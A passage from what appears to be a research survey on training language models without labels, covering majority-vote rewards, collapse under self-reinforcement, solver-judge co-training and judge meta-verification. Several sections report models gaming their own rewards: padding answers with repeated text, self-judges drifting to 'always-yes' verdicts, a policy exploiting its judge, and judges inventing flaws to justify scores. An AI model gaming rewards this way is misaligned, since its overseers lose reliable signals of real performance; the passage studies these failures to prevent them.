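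\text{Trajectory-level entropy:}\quad & \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \log p_t(y_t) \\
\text{Token-level entropy:}\quad & \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v) \\
\text{Self-certainty:}\quad & -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v} \log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

None of these measures uses a correct answer. The first two are high when the policy assigned high probability to the tokens it wrote. The third is high when the policy put nearly all its probability on one option for each next token, and the fourth when its probabilities were far from uniform over the vocabulary.

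### Accurate rewards from wrong votes

When TTRL training began on the AIME problems, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When the majority answer was wrong, the policy's wrong answers were so scattered that most still differed from it and correctly received no reward.

A formula from Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, shows when this luck runs out. If the majority answer is wrong and has a share *p*_m of the attempts, while the true answer has a share *p*_t, the share of wrong rewards is

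$$p_m + p_t$$

because every majority answer earns a reward it doesn't deserve and every correct answer misses one. With shares of 17% and 5%, 78% of the rewards are right. If the wrong answer's share grows to 90% and the true answer's falls to 1%, only 9% are.

High reward accuracy can also be misleading from the start. When the majority answer to a question is wrong, only wrong attempts earn a reward. The acceptance rate for correct answers is then zero, so *J*, which is that rate minus the acceptance rate for wrong answers, is negative. On its own, such a question trains the policy in the wrong direction, even if 78% of its rewards are right.

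### How training sharpens the first preference

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He and colleagues worked out where majority-vote training leads. They started from the usual objective, which seeks a high average reward and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the current policy π_k:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A standard result gives the policy that maximises this objective,

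$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the majority answer has a share *p* before the step and *p*\* at the optimum, then

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each full step therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *e*^(1/β), or about 2.72 when β = 1. If the majority answer starts with a 40% share, the first step raises its odds from 0.67 to 1.81, which is a 64% share. The next two steps raise its share to 83% and then 93%. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If it is wrong and the correct answer started with a 30% share, the correct answer's share falls to about 3.5% over the same three steps.

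He and colleagues call this process sharpening, since it concentrates probability on what the policy already preferred. They proved that the majority answer's share converges to 100%, a result that *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had also reached. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The majority answer stays the same throughout. This is likely with many votes, but with eight votes chance may pick a different winner, and training on other problems can change the policy's preference.
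- Each update makes at least some minimum progress. Real updates go only part of the way to the optimum. If an update covers a tenth of the distance, the first one raises the share from 40% to 42.4% instead of 64%. Convergence is slower, but the end point is the same.
- Each step measures the KL divergence from the latest policy. If the penalty always referred to the original policy, the optimum in the example would stay at 64%.

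The value of β is also an idealisation, because most of the experiments used no KL penalty. In one test, a penalty of β = 0.005 delayed the policy's collapse by only about 40 steps. This may be because, according to the formula, such a weak penalty lets the odds grow by a factor of *e*²⁰⁰.

To check the assumptions, the researchers trained on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per step. The majority answer's share of attempts started between 7% and 15% and reached about 99% within 50 steps, and the answer itself never changed.

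Confidence rewards have a similar effect. With trajectory-level entropy, the optimal policy raises each answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/(β*n*), where *n* is the answer's length, and then rescales the results. Among answers of equal length, this increases the probability of likelier answers relative to less likely ones. The argument doesn't directly apply to self-certainty, although that reward also favours concentrated probabilities.

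More votes don't solve the problem. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives a bound for questions on which the true answer is already the policy's likeliest. If it leads every rival by at least Δ, there are *K* possible answers and the policy votes *G* times, then

$$P(\text{wrong majority}) \le (K-1)\,e^{-G\Delta^2/2}$$

With two possible answers and a lead of 0.2, the bound is 28% for 64 votes and 0.6% for 256. But if a wrong answer leads, extra votes make the wrong pseudo-label more certain. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also separates sampling noise from errors in the policy's underlying majority, and concludes that those errors generally can't be identified without outside information.

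### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with the true answers, and tested both policies on three competition benchmarks. At first, the policy trained on votes matched or beat the one trained on true answers. Later, its benchmark accuracy and the share of correct rewards fell while its majority-vote reward kept rising. This is overoptimisation without a separate judge, because the policy can increase its reward by agreeing with itself more often.

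They next varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of attempts per question. The policy collapsed within 20 steps when updated on mini-batches of one question, and was most stable when updated on the whole batch of 64. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts per question and within 220 with 16, but runs with eight or fewer lasted the full pass through the data. With more attempts, the vote measures the policy's preference more reliably but also reinforces it faster. Even with the most stable settings combined, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

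The five rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | How the policy failed |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability | Answers became too short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Answers filled with repeated text |
| Token-level entropy | Answers filled with repeated text |

The formula favours short answers because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.99, an answer of 100 tokens gets a reward of 0.37 and one of 500 tokens gets only 0.007. Both entropy rewards divide by length, which removes this advantage. But repeated text is very predictable, so adding more of it raises the per-token average.

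In experiments on single problems, the method corrected few wrong answers. He et al. trained the same model separately on each of 25 problems for 100 passes, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 runs, the policy only became more certain of the answer it first preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, the preferred answer changed, from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one.

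Wrong pseudo-labels appear to cause most of the decline on larger datasets. Wang and colleagues, who developed the CARE labelling system, trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes. In these runs, the votes became steadily less accurate before performance fell sharply. When they repeated the runs without the questions whose majority answer was wrong, performance stayed stable. Identifying those questions requires an answer key, so this method can't prevent the decline when there are no labels.

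Other studies found the same instability. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested votes and self-certainty on several combinations of model and subject. With votes, training stayed stable only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, on mathematics problems. With self-certainty, that combination also collapsed after about 200 steps. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that internal rewards could match or beat true labels early in training when the starting model was a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models gained little. According to He and colleagues, the study attributes the early gains to learning the expected output format, and the later losses to suppressing the uncertain linking words that help the model reason. A short run can therefore show a large improvement even if the model has gained little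 new ability.

### Why more questions can make training less stable

A study by He and colleagues found that training on majority votes was more likely to collapse with more data, whereas in ordinary supervised learning more data usually reduces overfitting. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k, using 600 steps of 32 problems each for every run. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes, 32, 128 and 512, with three random seeds, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and the runs with 512 always did.

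Every run had the same number of steps, so the policy saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set but only about once in the largest. Repetition alone can't explain the collapse. He and colleagues suggest that with few problems the policy overfits locally, becoming certain of a few specific answers without changing its general behaviour. The KL divergence from the starting policy supports this, as it reached only 0.057 with 32 problems, about half its value with 512. GRPO probably contributes too, because once all attempts at a problem agree, their advantages are zero and the problem stops changing the policy. A small set soon reaches that point, while a large one keeps supplying problems on which the attempts disagree.

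Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, developed a mathematical explanation. In this model, each problem has two possible answers, and the policy's log-odds between them are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here *u*ᵢ belongs to problem *i* alone, *v* is shared by all *N* problems, and λ measures how strongly *v* affects each one. In a language model, *v* could be a tendency to give a certain number or a short answer. Training changes *u*ᵢ only when problem *i* is in the batch, so the answer to each problem settles separately, at a rate proportional to 1/*N*. But training on any problem can change *v*, so *v* changes at a rate that doesn't depend on *N*.

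While problems are undecided, a small shared bias grows, because it tips some votes and the resulting rewards strengthen it. With three votes per problem, this happens as long as the leading answer has a share below about 79%. With more problems, each takes longer to settle, which gives the bias more time to grow. Above a critical number of problems, the policy gives the same answer to all of them:

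$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\big(F^*/F(a)\big)}$$

In this formula, δ is the size of the initial random bias, *F*(*a*) is how fast a problem sharpens at its starting confidence *a*, and *F*\* is the highest such speed. Halving λ roughly quadruples the critical number. Models that start less confident collapse with fewer problems, because more of their answers are undecided.

In simulations with λ = 0.1, the critical number was about 536, close to the range in which He and colleagues saw stability end. Ding chose this value of λ and did not measure it in a language model, so the match does not confirm the result. A small neural network trained to compare sums of digits gives better evidence. When Ding removed the shared direction from the network, no run collapsed, and restoring it brought the collapse back. However, when Ding used the network before training to predict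 whether most runs would collapse, the predictions were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

### Test-time training on small sets

Test-time training often uses small sets of questions, so He and colleagues propose it as a safe use of internal rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition, without using the answers. Accuracy rose and then levelled off, both on those problems and on AIME 2024, which was not in the training set. When they trained on DAPO-17k with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell, as usual.

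Zuo and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their largest training set, MATH-500, was about the same size as the 512-problem set on which He and colleagues saw collapse. But Zuo and colleagues made only ten passes over it, compared with nearly 38 in the run that collapsed.

Small sets do not guarantee a gain. When Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 into five difficulty levels, the smallest model gained 45 percentage points on the easiest level but 17 on the hardest. When they trained Mistral-Nemo on AIME 2024, its score fell from 0.8% to zero. They attribute other failed runs on that test to an unsuitable sampling temperature and batch size. Without the correct answers, a developer can't tell from the reward whether a run is succeeding, because agreement rises in both successful and failed runs.

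### How wrong votes can help on other problems

Sharpening can't explain all of the early gains. If training only made the policy more certain of the answer it already gave most often to each problem, its accuracy could not exceed that of its initial majority vote. But after TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single answers were more accurate than its majority votes had been before training. Its majority votes also improved, from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, so training on some problems must have helped it with others.

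He et al. saw a policy improve even when its training labels were wrong. They chose 32 problems on which more than 40% of the starting model's attempts gave the same wrong answer. After about 100 steps, none of the majority votes was right, but the policy's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. They also trained separately on six problems whose highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and the policy learned to solve two problems outside the training set. They suggest that greater certainty helps wherever the policy already leans towards the right answer, even if it became more certain by training on wrong answers.

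*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a more precise explanation. Each training step adds up the gradients from all the problems in the batch, where a gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's weights. At typical batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's answer to it. The effect of a wrong vote therefore depends on whether the gradients from many wrong votes point in the same direction.

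For *B* gradients with typical length *s* and average alignment ρ, the length of their sum is

$$s\sqrt{B\,\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big)}$$

If 256 gradients of length 1 have no alignment, their sum has a length of 16. With an alignment of 0.022, which Wilson and colleagues measured for true-label gradients on problems where the majority answer was correct, the sum has a length of about 41. The errors introduced by wrong votes were 30 to 60 times less aligned, so they largely cancelled out. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of 256 problems, but the combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

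The researchers repeated the gradient measurements on five models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. In each model, majority votes and true labels gave the same average gradient direction, within measurement error. Flipping 30% of the true labels at random shortened the update without changing its direction, but flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length ruined the direction. A learned reward model's direction also differed measurably from the true one, because the model gave higher scores to the same kinds of answer on every problem. This agrees with the earlier finding that systematic errors do more harm than random ones, so a separate judge could make fewer errors than a vote and still be a worse guide.

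Despite the agreement at each step, the full runs ended differently. Training on true labels led to more accurate majority votes on new problems, while training on votes mainly brought single answers closer to the majority. Wilson and colleagues measured the alignment of errors before training and after 10 and 20 steps, so their result describes early training best. It is compatible with Ding's account if errors are scattered at first and a shared bias grows later. Their theory also predicts trouble when the policy returns to the same problems so often that errors accumulate. But the 32-problem runs returned to each problem 600 times without losing benchmark accuracy, perhaps because the problems had stopped producing updates by then.

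### Attempts to prevent the collapse

He et al. regard the collapse as a fundamental limit because tuning delayed it but never prevented it. Later methods change the reward or the update, and some have kept training stable for as long as the researchers ran it.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to the final answer's tokens. Under majority voting, a policy can increase its reward by making a common answer more likely, regardless of its reasoning. In the paper's experiments, the policy eventually gave the same answer to entire batches of questions. The proposed method still rewards common answers but blocks the update on the answer tokens, so training can change only the surrounding reasoning and formatting. It also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to each answer's share of the attempts, and adds short extra answers that the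 model gives after comparing pairs of solutions.

They trained on 7,500 problems, well above the size at which He and colleagues saw collapse. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks in mathematics, code and general tasks:

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Answer tokens blocked | True labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
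| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

The new method's scores are close to those from training with true labels. For methods that collapsed late in training, the table reports the version of the policy that scored best on a labelled validation set. The table therefore understates the practical advantage of a stable method, since a developer without labels couldn't identify that version. But blocking the answer tokens doesn't correct a wrong consensus, and the reasoning can still change to support it.

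Another approach is to make the vote less dependent on one policy. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also has the model answer a rephrased version of each question and uses agreement across the two versions. Its votes remained accurate on models for which ordinary voting became much less accurate. Tan and colleagues instead pool the answers of several policies and give less weight to the majority answer when confidence is low. In their experiments, this method improved on the best single-policy method by 6.2%, came within 3.6% of training with true labels, and kept improving as they added unlabelled data. However, policies with similar training may still share mistakes.

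Tan and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the rewards on an arithmetic task to compare the harm done by different errors. With the total error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. During training, the errors in single-policy rewards shifted towards rewarding wrong answers.

Developers could also replace the vote with an explicit check. When He et al. had a policy verify its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, accuracy kept rising throughout the run. This approach belongs with methods that train one model both to solve problems and to judge solutions.

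### Do larger models vote more reliably?

Zuo and colleagues report larger gains from TTRL for larger models, which they attribute to more accurate votes. The table averages accuracy over three mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, with a separate training run for each test:

| Model | Before TTRL | After TTRL | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.5% | 41.0% | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.1% | 54.9% | 23.8 |
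| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8% | 48.5% | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.4% | 51.1% | 18.7 |

In each pair, the larger model gained more. But the 32B model started slightly below the 7B model in its pair, so part of its gain may come from learning to present answers properly rather than from better votes.

In long runs on large datasets, however, He and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3B Llama-based model lasted about 40 steps longer than its 8B counterpart. They suggest that larger models fit wrong pseudo-labels more quickly. *Co-rewarding* also reports a sharp decline under majority voting for Qwen3-8B-Base. A larger model may therefore gain more from a short run on a small dataset but collapse sooner in a long run on a large one. The collapse experiments only test models up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models, and none of these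 studies uses votes to train a model with more than 32 billion.

Earlier training mattered at least as much as size. In a run on DAPO-17k, more than 80% of rewards were correct throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had trained further on worked reasoning. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model of the same size, the share fell nearly to zero by step 200. The larger Llama-3.1-8B base model failed by step 40.

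### Using collapse to choose a model

He et al. used these differences to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true labels. Their "model collapse step" is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards are correct. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more from training with true labels. The measure predicted these gains better than a common alternative, comparing a model's success rate in one attempt with its success rate in 256.

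The test can also be quick. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven models failed after 14 to 195 steps, and their ranking stayed much the same. The researchers estimate that these runs used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on true answers.

The test needs labels, although they describe it as free of them. The training uses none, but finding the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct means comparing those rewards with true answers. The test can save a developer computation where an answer key exists, but without one it would need a different sign of collapse.

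## Can one model learn to solve and to judge together without labels?

A majority vote can't detect an error that the policy makes nearly every time, but a judge that reads the solution might. In co-training, one model alternates between solving questions and judging solutions, and learns from both. But without an answer key, the labels that teach it to judge must also come from the model.

Co-training a solver and a judge in one set of weights works well when the labels are correct. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, trained models on mathematics problems with known answers while also teaching each model to say "Yes" or "No" when asked whether its own solution was correct. The model then used these verdicts to choose among its answers to new problems. On MATH-500, it needed up to 32 times less sampling than a model trained only to solve, and its accuracy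 with a single answer also improved.

### How CoVerRL trains both roles

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, replaced the true labels with majority votes. Training on a question has six steps:

1. The model writes 32 solutions, and their most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
2. The model switches to judging. It reads up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer, checks each one step by step and gives a verdict.
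3. Training drops the question unless more than half of the verdicts are positive.
4. If the question stays, the model also judges a solution that reached the rarest answer. It gives as many verdicts on this solution as it gave on the majority answer.
5. After each negative verdict, the model reads the criticism and writes six revised solutions.
6. GRPO updates the model on all of this work. Solutions and revisions earn a reward for reaching the majority answer. Verdicts earn one for calling the majority answer correct and the rarest answer wrong.

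Using several verdicts in step 3 amplifies the judge's tendency to accept or reject an answer. Suppose the judge gives eight independent verdicts on a wrong majority answer. The question is kept 17% of the time if each verdict has a 40% chance of being positive, and 94% of the time if each has an 80% chance.

The equal numbers in step 4 keep the judge from learning to give the same verdict every time. Pan and colleagues also added majority votes to an earlier method for checking and revising solutions, without this balance. The judge came to reject almost everything, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. That version also used a different training algorithm, so the imbalance may not be the only cause.

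GRPO adds a further correction. If a share *p* of the verdicts on an answer are "correct", the strength of the update to the judge is proportional to

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

If a judge accepts the majority answer 95% of the time and the rarest answer 50% of the time, the two answers get weights of 0.22 and 0.50, so the judge learns more from the rarest answer, which it is unsure about. But the weight is also small when the judge accepts nearly every wrong answer, so the method needs a judge that already rejects some of them.

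### Cleaner labels and better answers

The researchers trained three models with CoVerRL on the MATH training set and compared them with models trained by TTRL, which uses plain voting. They tracked label accuracy, the share of questions whose pseudo-label is right, and reward accuracy, the share of individual rewards that match those an answer key would give. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reward accuracy under TTRL fell from about 95% to 80%, and label accuracy stayed around 70%. Under CoVerRL, reward accuracy stayed above 90% and label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%. The largest model did slightly worse, with an average reward accuracy of 88% over its run.

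The next table averages accuracy over MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. In the last column, the model checks its first answer and may revise it once:

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, after checking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4 | 33.1 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

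The models trained on votes gained nothing from checking their answers. CoVerRL led by 2.7 to 3.8 points on first answers and by 4.7 to 5.9 points when both methods could revise.

Part of the rise in label accuracy comes from filtering out questions. The judge of Qwen3-1.7B-Base rejected about 22% of wrong solutions early in training and nearly 50% later, while wrongly rejecting only about 5% of correct ones. If those rates also hold for whole questions, label accuracies of 75% early and 88% later imply that about 71% and 79% of the majority answers were right. On this rough estimate, the accuracy of the majority answers rose by 8 points, and filtering added 4 points to label accuracy early in training and 9 later.

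On harder questions, where perhaps only 20% of the majority answers are right, the same filter would raise label accuracy to just 32%.

### How good did the judge become?

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging its own answers to MATH-500 rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. The model also became a better solver, which makes its answers easier to judge. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored 50% before training, when half of the model's first answers were right, and 77% afterwards. The model's lead over that simple rule grew from 4 points to 10.

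On AIME 2024, the model's judging accuracy rose from 12.9% to 58.8%. Only 14.6% of the trained model's first answers were right, so rejecting all of them would have been 85% accurate. If the model was judging those same answers, it must have accepted between 31% and 48% of the wrong ones, and at most 26% of the answers it accepted were right. Llama's judging accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell slightly, from 56.9% to 55.2%.

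The judging skill carried over to answers from other models. On RewardBench, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 58.6 to 70.0, ahead of Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 66.2. The two Qwen models started near 50, the score for guessing between two answers, and reached 56.4 and 60.9.

Pan and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. These averages come from their results on the same four tests:

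| Version | First answer | After checking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full CoVerRL | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| No questions dropped | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Judge not trained | 33.4 | 33.5 |
| No training on revisions | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| Lower limit on each update | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| Majority vote | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| Majority vote, dropping questions with little agreement | 35.2 | 35.0 |

The method was hardly better than voting when the judge was untrained. Training the judge helped even with the filter off, so practice at judging and revising seems to improve the model itself.

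The fifth row concerns a cap on how far one update can raise a token's probability. CoVerRL used a higher cap than the voting baseline. When both use the same cap, CoVerRL's lead shrinks to 1.3 points on first answers and 1.7 after checking. The researchers kept the lower cap for voting because voting collapsed with the higher one, so tolerating larger updates is itself an advantage of CoVerRL.

The last row shows a filter that takes less compute and drops any question whose majority answer has less than 20% of the votes. It gave more than half of CoVerRL's gain on first answers. But as training made the model's answers more consistent, fewer questions fell below the threshold, and label accuracy returned to the level of plain voting.

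The judge also had to reason before its verdict. Without that reasoning, its replies shrank from more than 500 tokens to a bare verdict within 100 steps, and it remained less accurate.

### Frozen and updated judges

An untrained judge may get worse as the policy improves. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, tested this with a method that uses the judge only where it is likely to help:

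- If at least 60% of the attempts agree, the majority answer becomes the label, and the question serves to train the judge.
- Between 40% and 60%, the majority answer becomes the label and the judge plays no part, because it was no more accurate than the vote in this range.
- Below 40%, the judge tests the five most common answers by substituting each into the problem, eight times per answer. The most common answer that passes more than half of its tests becomes the label. If none does, training skips the question.

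A wrong acceptance costs the judge 0.8 points of reward and a wrong rejection 0.3, which pushes it to be strict.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 mathematics problems, once with an updated judge and once with a frozen one. The frozen judge's error rate rose above 35% as the solver improved, while the updated judge's fell. This fits the earlier finding that judges overlook more of a strong solver's mistakes. On AIME 2025, the policy scored 18.2% with the updated judge and 9.8% with the frozen one. Reward accuracy stayed around 80%, whereas under plain voting it was about 40% late in training.

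The judge accounts for only part of the method's gains. Li and colleagues also gave a bonus to correct-looking solutions of unusual length, to keep the policy from settling on one template. Without the bonus, adding the judge raised average accuracy across five tests from 35.8% to 37.0%, though accuracy fell on two of them. Adding the bonus raised the average by another 5.4 points. The judge also remained lenient, with a false positive ratio (apparently the share of wrong answers it accepted) of about 0.6.

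Training with true labels still gave better results on average over six tests, by 3.1 points for the 4B model and 6.2 for an 8B model. After a second stage without the bonus, the 4B model trained without labels outscored the one trained with labels on three tests, 50.5% to 48.0%, but the researchers report no such second stage for the model trained with labels.

Freezing the judge can reduce the harm from training a model on its own scores, but it did not prevent it in one study. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied image generators that score their own pictures, with a judge that either used a fixed copy of the weights or shared the weights being trained. In both versions, the judge's scores rose while the ratings of an independent panel of models fell. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their descriptions, the generator lost 7.6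 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one.

The two judges failed differently. Chen and Pan tested both on a fixed set of paired good and bad images. The frozen judge kept ranking the good image higher 81% of the time, but the shared judge's accuracy fell to 63% because training the generator had also changed the judge. The frozen judge became out of date as the generator moved away from its starting point, and its correlation with the panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

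They then retrained the previously frozen judge on its own labels every 2,000 steps. Agreement with the panel recovered each time, but the peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. Outside scores for one image in 16 fixed the problem. The problem may be less severe in mathematics, where votes on final answers provide information that these image judges lacked. Still, the experiment shows that updating a judge isn't enough if the new labels repeat its mistakes.

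### When the verdict is the reward

In CoVerRL, a lenient judge can only stop filtering; it can't raise the reward for a solution, because that reward depends on the vote. Leniency is a greater risk when the judge's verdict is the reward, because the model can then increase its reward either by writing better answers or by judging less strictly.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) saw the second outcome in *Soft-SVeRL*. Their 7-billion-parameter model followed written instructions and judged its own answers against a checklist. Its score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, while its reward improved. The researchers call this "always-yes collapse".

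They stabilised training by adding checklist items with known labels and recent answers on which the judge was confident, and by penalising positive verdicts on items in failed answers. The model reached 77.0% after 100 steps. With a separate 20-billion-parameter judge, it reached 84.2% after 500 steps. The stabilised self-judging run relied on trusted labels and was shorter than the run that collapsed.

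The experiment with arithmetic puzzles by He and colleagues turned out better without such labels. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. Finding the expression can be hard, but checking it takes only some counting and arithmetic. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles, using the model's own verdicts as rewards and a program to check whether answers were actually correct.

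Reward accuracy dipped around step 200, which the researchers attribute to the policy trying to exploit the judge. It then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. Both models did much better than with a confidence reward.

Rewards that are just over 50% accurate can still teach a model if *J*, the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, is positive. Suppose 40% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 95% of those and 75% of the wrong ones. Then 53% of the rewards are right, and *J* is 0.2.

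The wording of the judge's instructions also mattered. One prompt listed four checks, and the other also told the judge not to look for its own solution and to reject missing or invalid expressions immediately. The 1.7B base model succeeded only with the second prompt, but the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. Its accuracy started above 60% and passed 80%.

He et al. count this as an external reward, one that stays reliable as the policy improves, and cite DeepSeekMath-V2 as further support. A program that checks arithmetic is reliable in this way, but a language model asked to do the same check can still be fooled, as the dip at step 200 suggests. Countdown also has a complete definition of a correct answer that fits in a few lines of the prompt, unlike most questions that need a learned judge.

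### Has the judge escaped the vote?

CoVerRL never teaches the judge that a majority answer is wrong. If the judge rejects the answer, CoVerRL drops the question and gives those verdicts no reward. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, CoVerRL keeps the question and rewards the mistaken verdicts. The judge can learn to catch a common error only by applying what it has learned from uncommon ones. This should work when both kinds of error involve the same slip, such as faulty arithmetic, but is less likely to work when most of the policy's solutions rest on the same misconception.

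Li and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. Its judge learns from the vote on questions with strong agreement, and from labels it chose itself on questions with little agreement. So neither method has a source of correction outside the model, although co-training slows the sharpening that pure voting causes.

The runs were also short. Two passes over the standard 7,500 MATH problems, at 64 problems per step, take about 235 steps. The single pass by Li and colleagues took about 440. Under the most stable settings that He and colleagues found, plain voting lasted about 1,000 steps before it collapsed. Co-training clearly outperformed voting within these short runs, where voting was already deteriorating, but it might still have collapsed in longer ones.

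The models in these two studies had at most 8 billion parameters, and all the training questions had the short final answers that voting requires. The judge used by Li and colleagues receives only the proposed answer, so it would miss a faulty argument that reaches the right result. Their method gave mixed results on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and larger gains at 4 and 8 billion. Li and colleagues expect weak models to benefit less because they produce few confident, correct answers for the judge to learn from.

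A longer run would need to go well past 1,000 steps, with an answer key used only for measurement. The most informative figure would be the share of wrong majority answers that the judge accepts. If the judge is drifting towards the policy's errors, that share will rise even while the reward stays high. Testing the judge on both a fixed set of solutions and the policy's latest ones would show whether the judge is getting worse or the errors are getting harder to detect.

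Researchers would also need to report how many questions the filter drops and how hard those questions are, since label accuracy could otherwise rise because only easy questions remain. They would need several runs with different random seeds, because in one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten runs against the same kind of judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Finally, they would need to train a new policy against the finished judge. Neither co-training study did this, so it is unknown how well these judges would work as rewards for any other model.

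## Can repeated checking produce labels good enough to train the next judge?

The co-training methods took their labels from votes on short final answers, but a proof has no such answer. A developer can instead have a judge read the same proof many times, combine its criticisms into a label, and train the next judge on these labels. This replaces expert time with computation. It can work if the judge is likely to notice in one reading a flaw it missed in another, but it fails if the judge misses the same flaw every time.

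### Training a judge to give real reasons

DeepSeek used repeated checking to build its proof-writing model, DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, favouring those that ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with small errors or omitted details, and 0 to a fatally flawed one. The paper's main text doesn't say how many proofs they scored.

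The judge learned to list a proof's flaws and then give its own score, *s*′. If the experts' score was *s*, its reward was

$$1 - |s' - s|$$

For a fatally flawed proof, a score of 0 earned the full reward, 0.5 earned half and 1 earned nothing.

This reward does not depend on the list of flaws, so a judge could give a bad proof the right score, invent a flaw to justify it, and still receive the full reward. Right verdicts with wrong reasons are common even in recent models. Kong and colleagues had 11 models judge 888 proofs that experts had annotated. When they counted only rejections with sound reasons, the share of invalid proofs rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, it fell from 73% to 55%.

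DeepSeek's remedy was meta-verification, in which a second judge checks the first judge's criticisms. Experts rated a set of the first judge's analyses on whether the reported flaws existed and justified its score, and the second judge, the meta-verifier, learned from these ratings. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the first judge's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score supported by an invented flaw could earn nothing.

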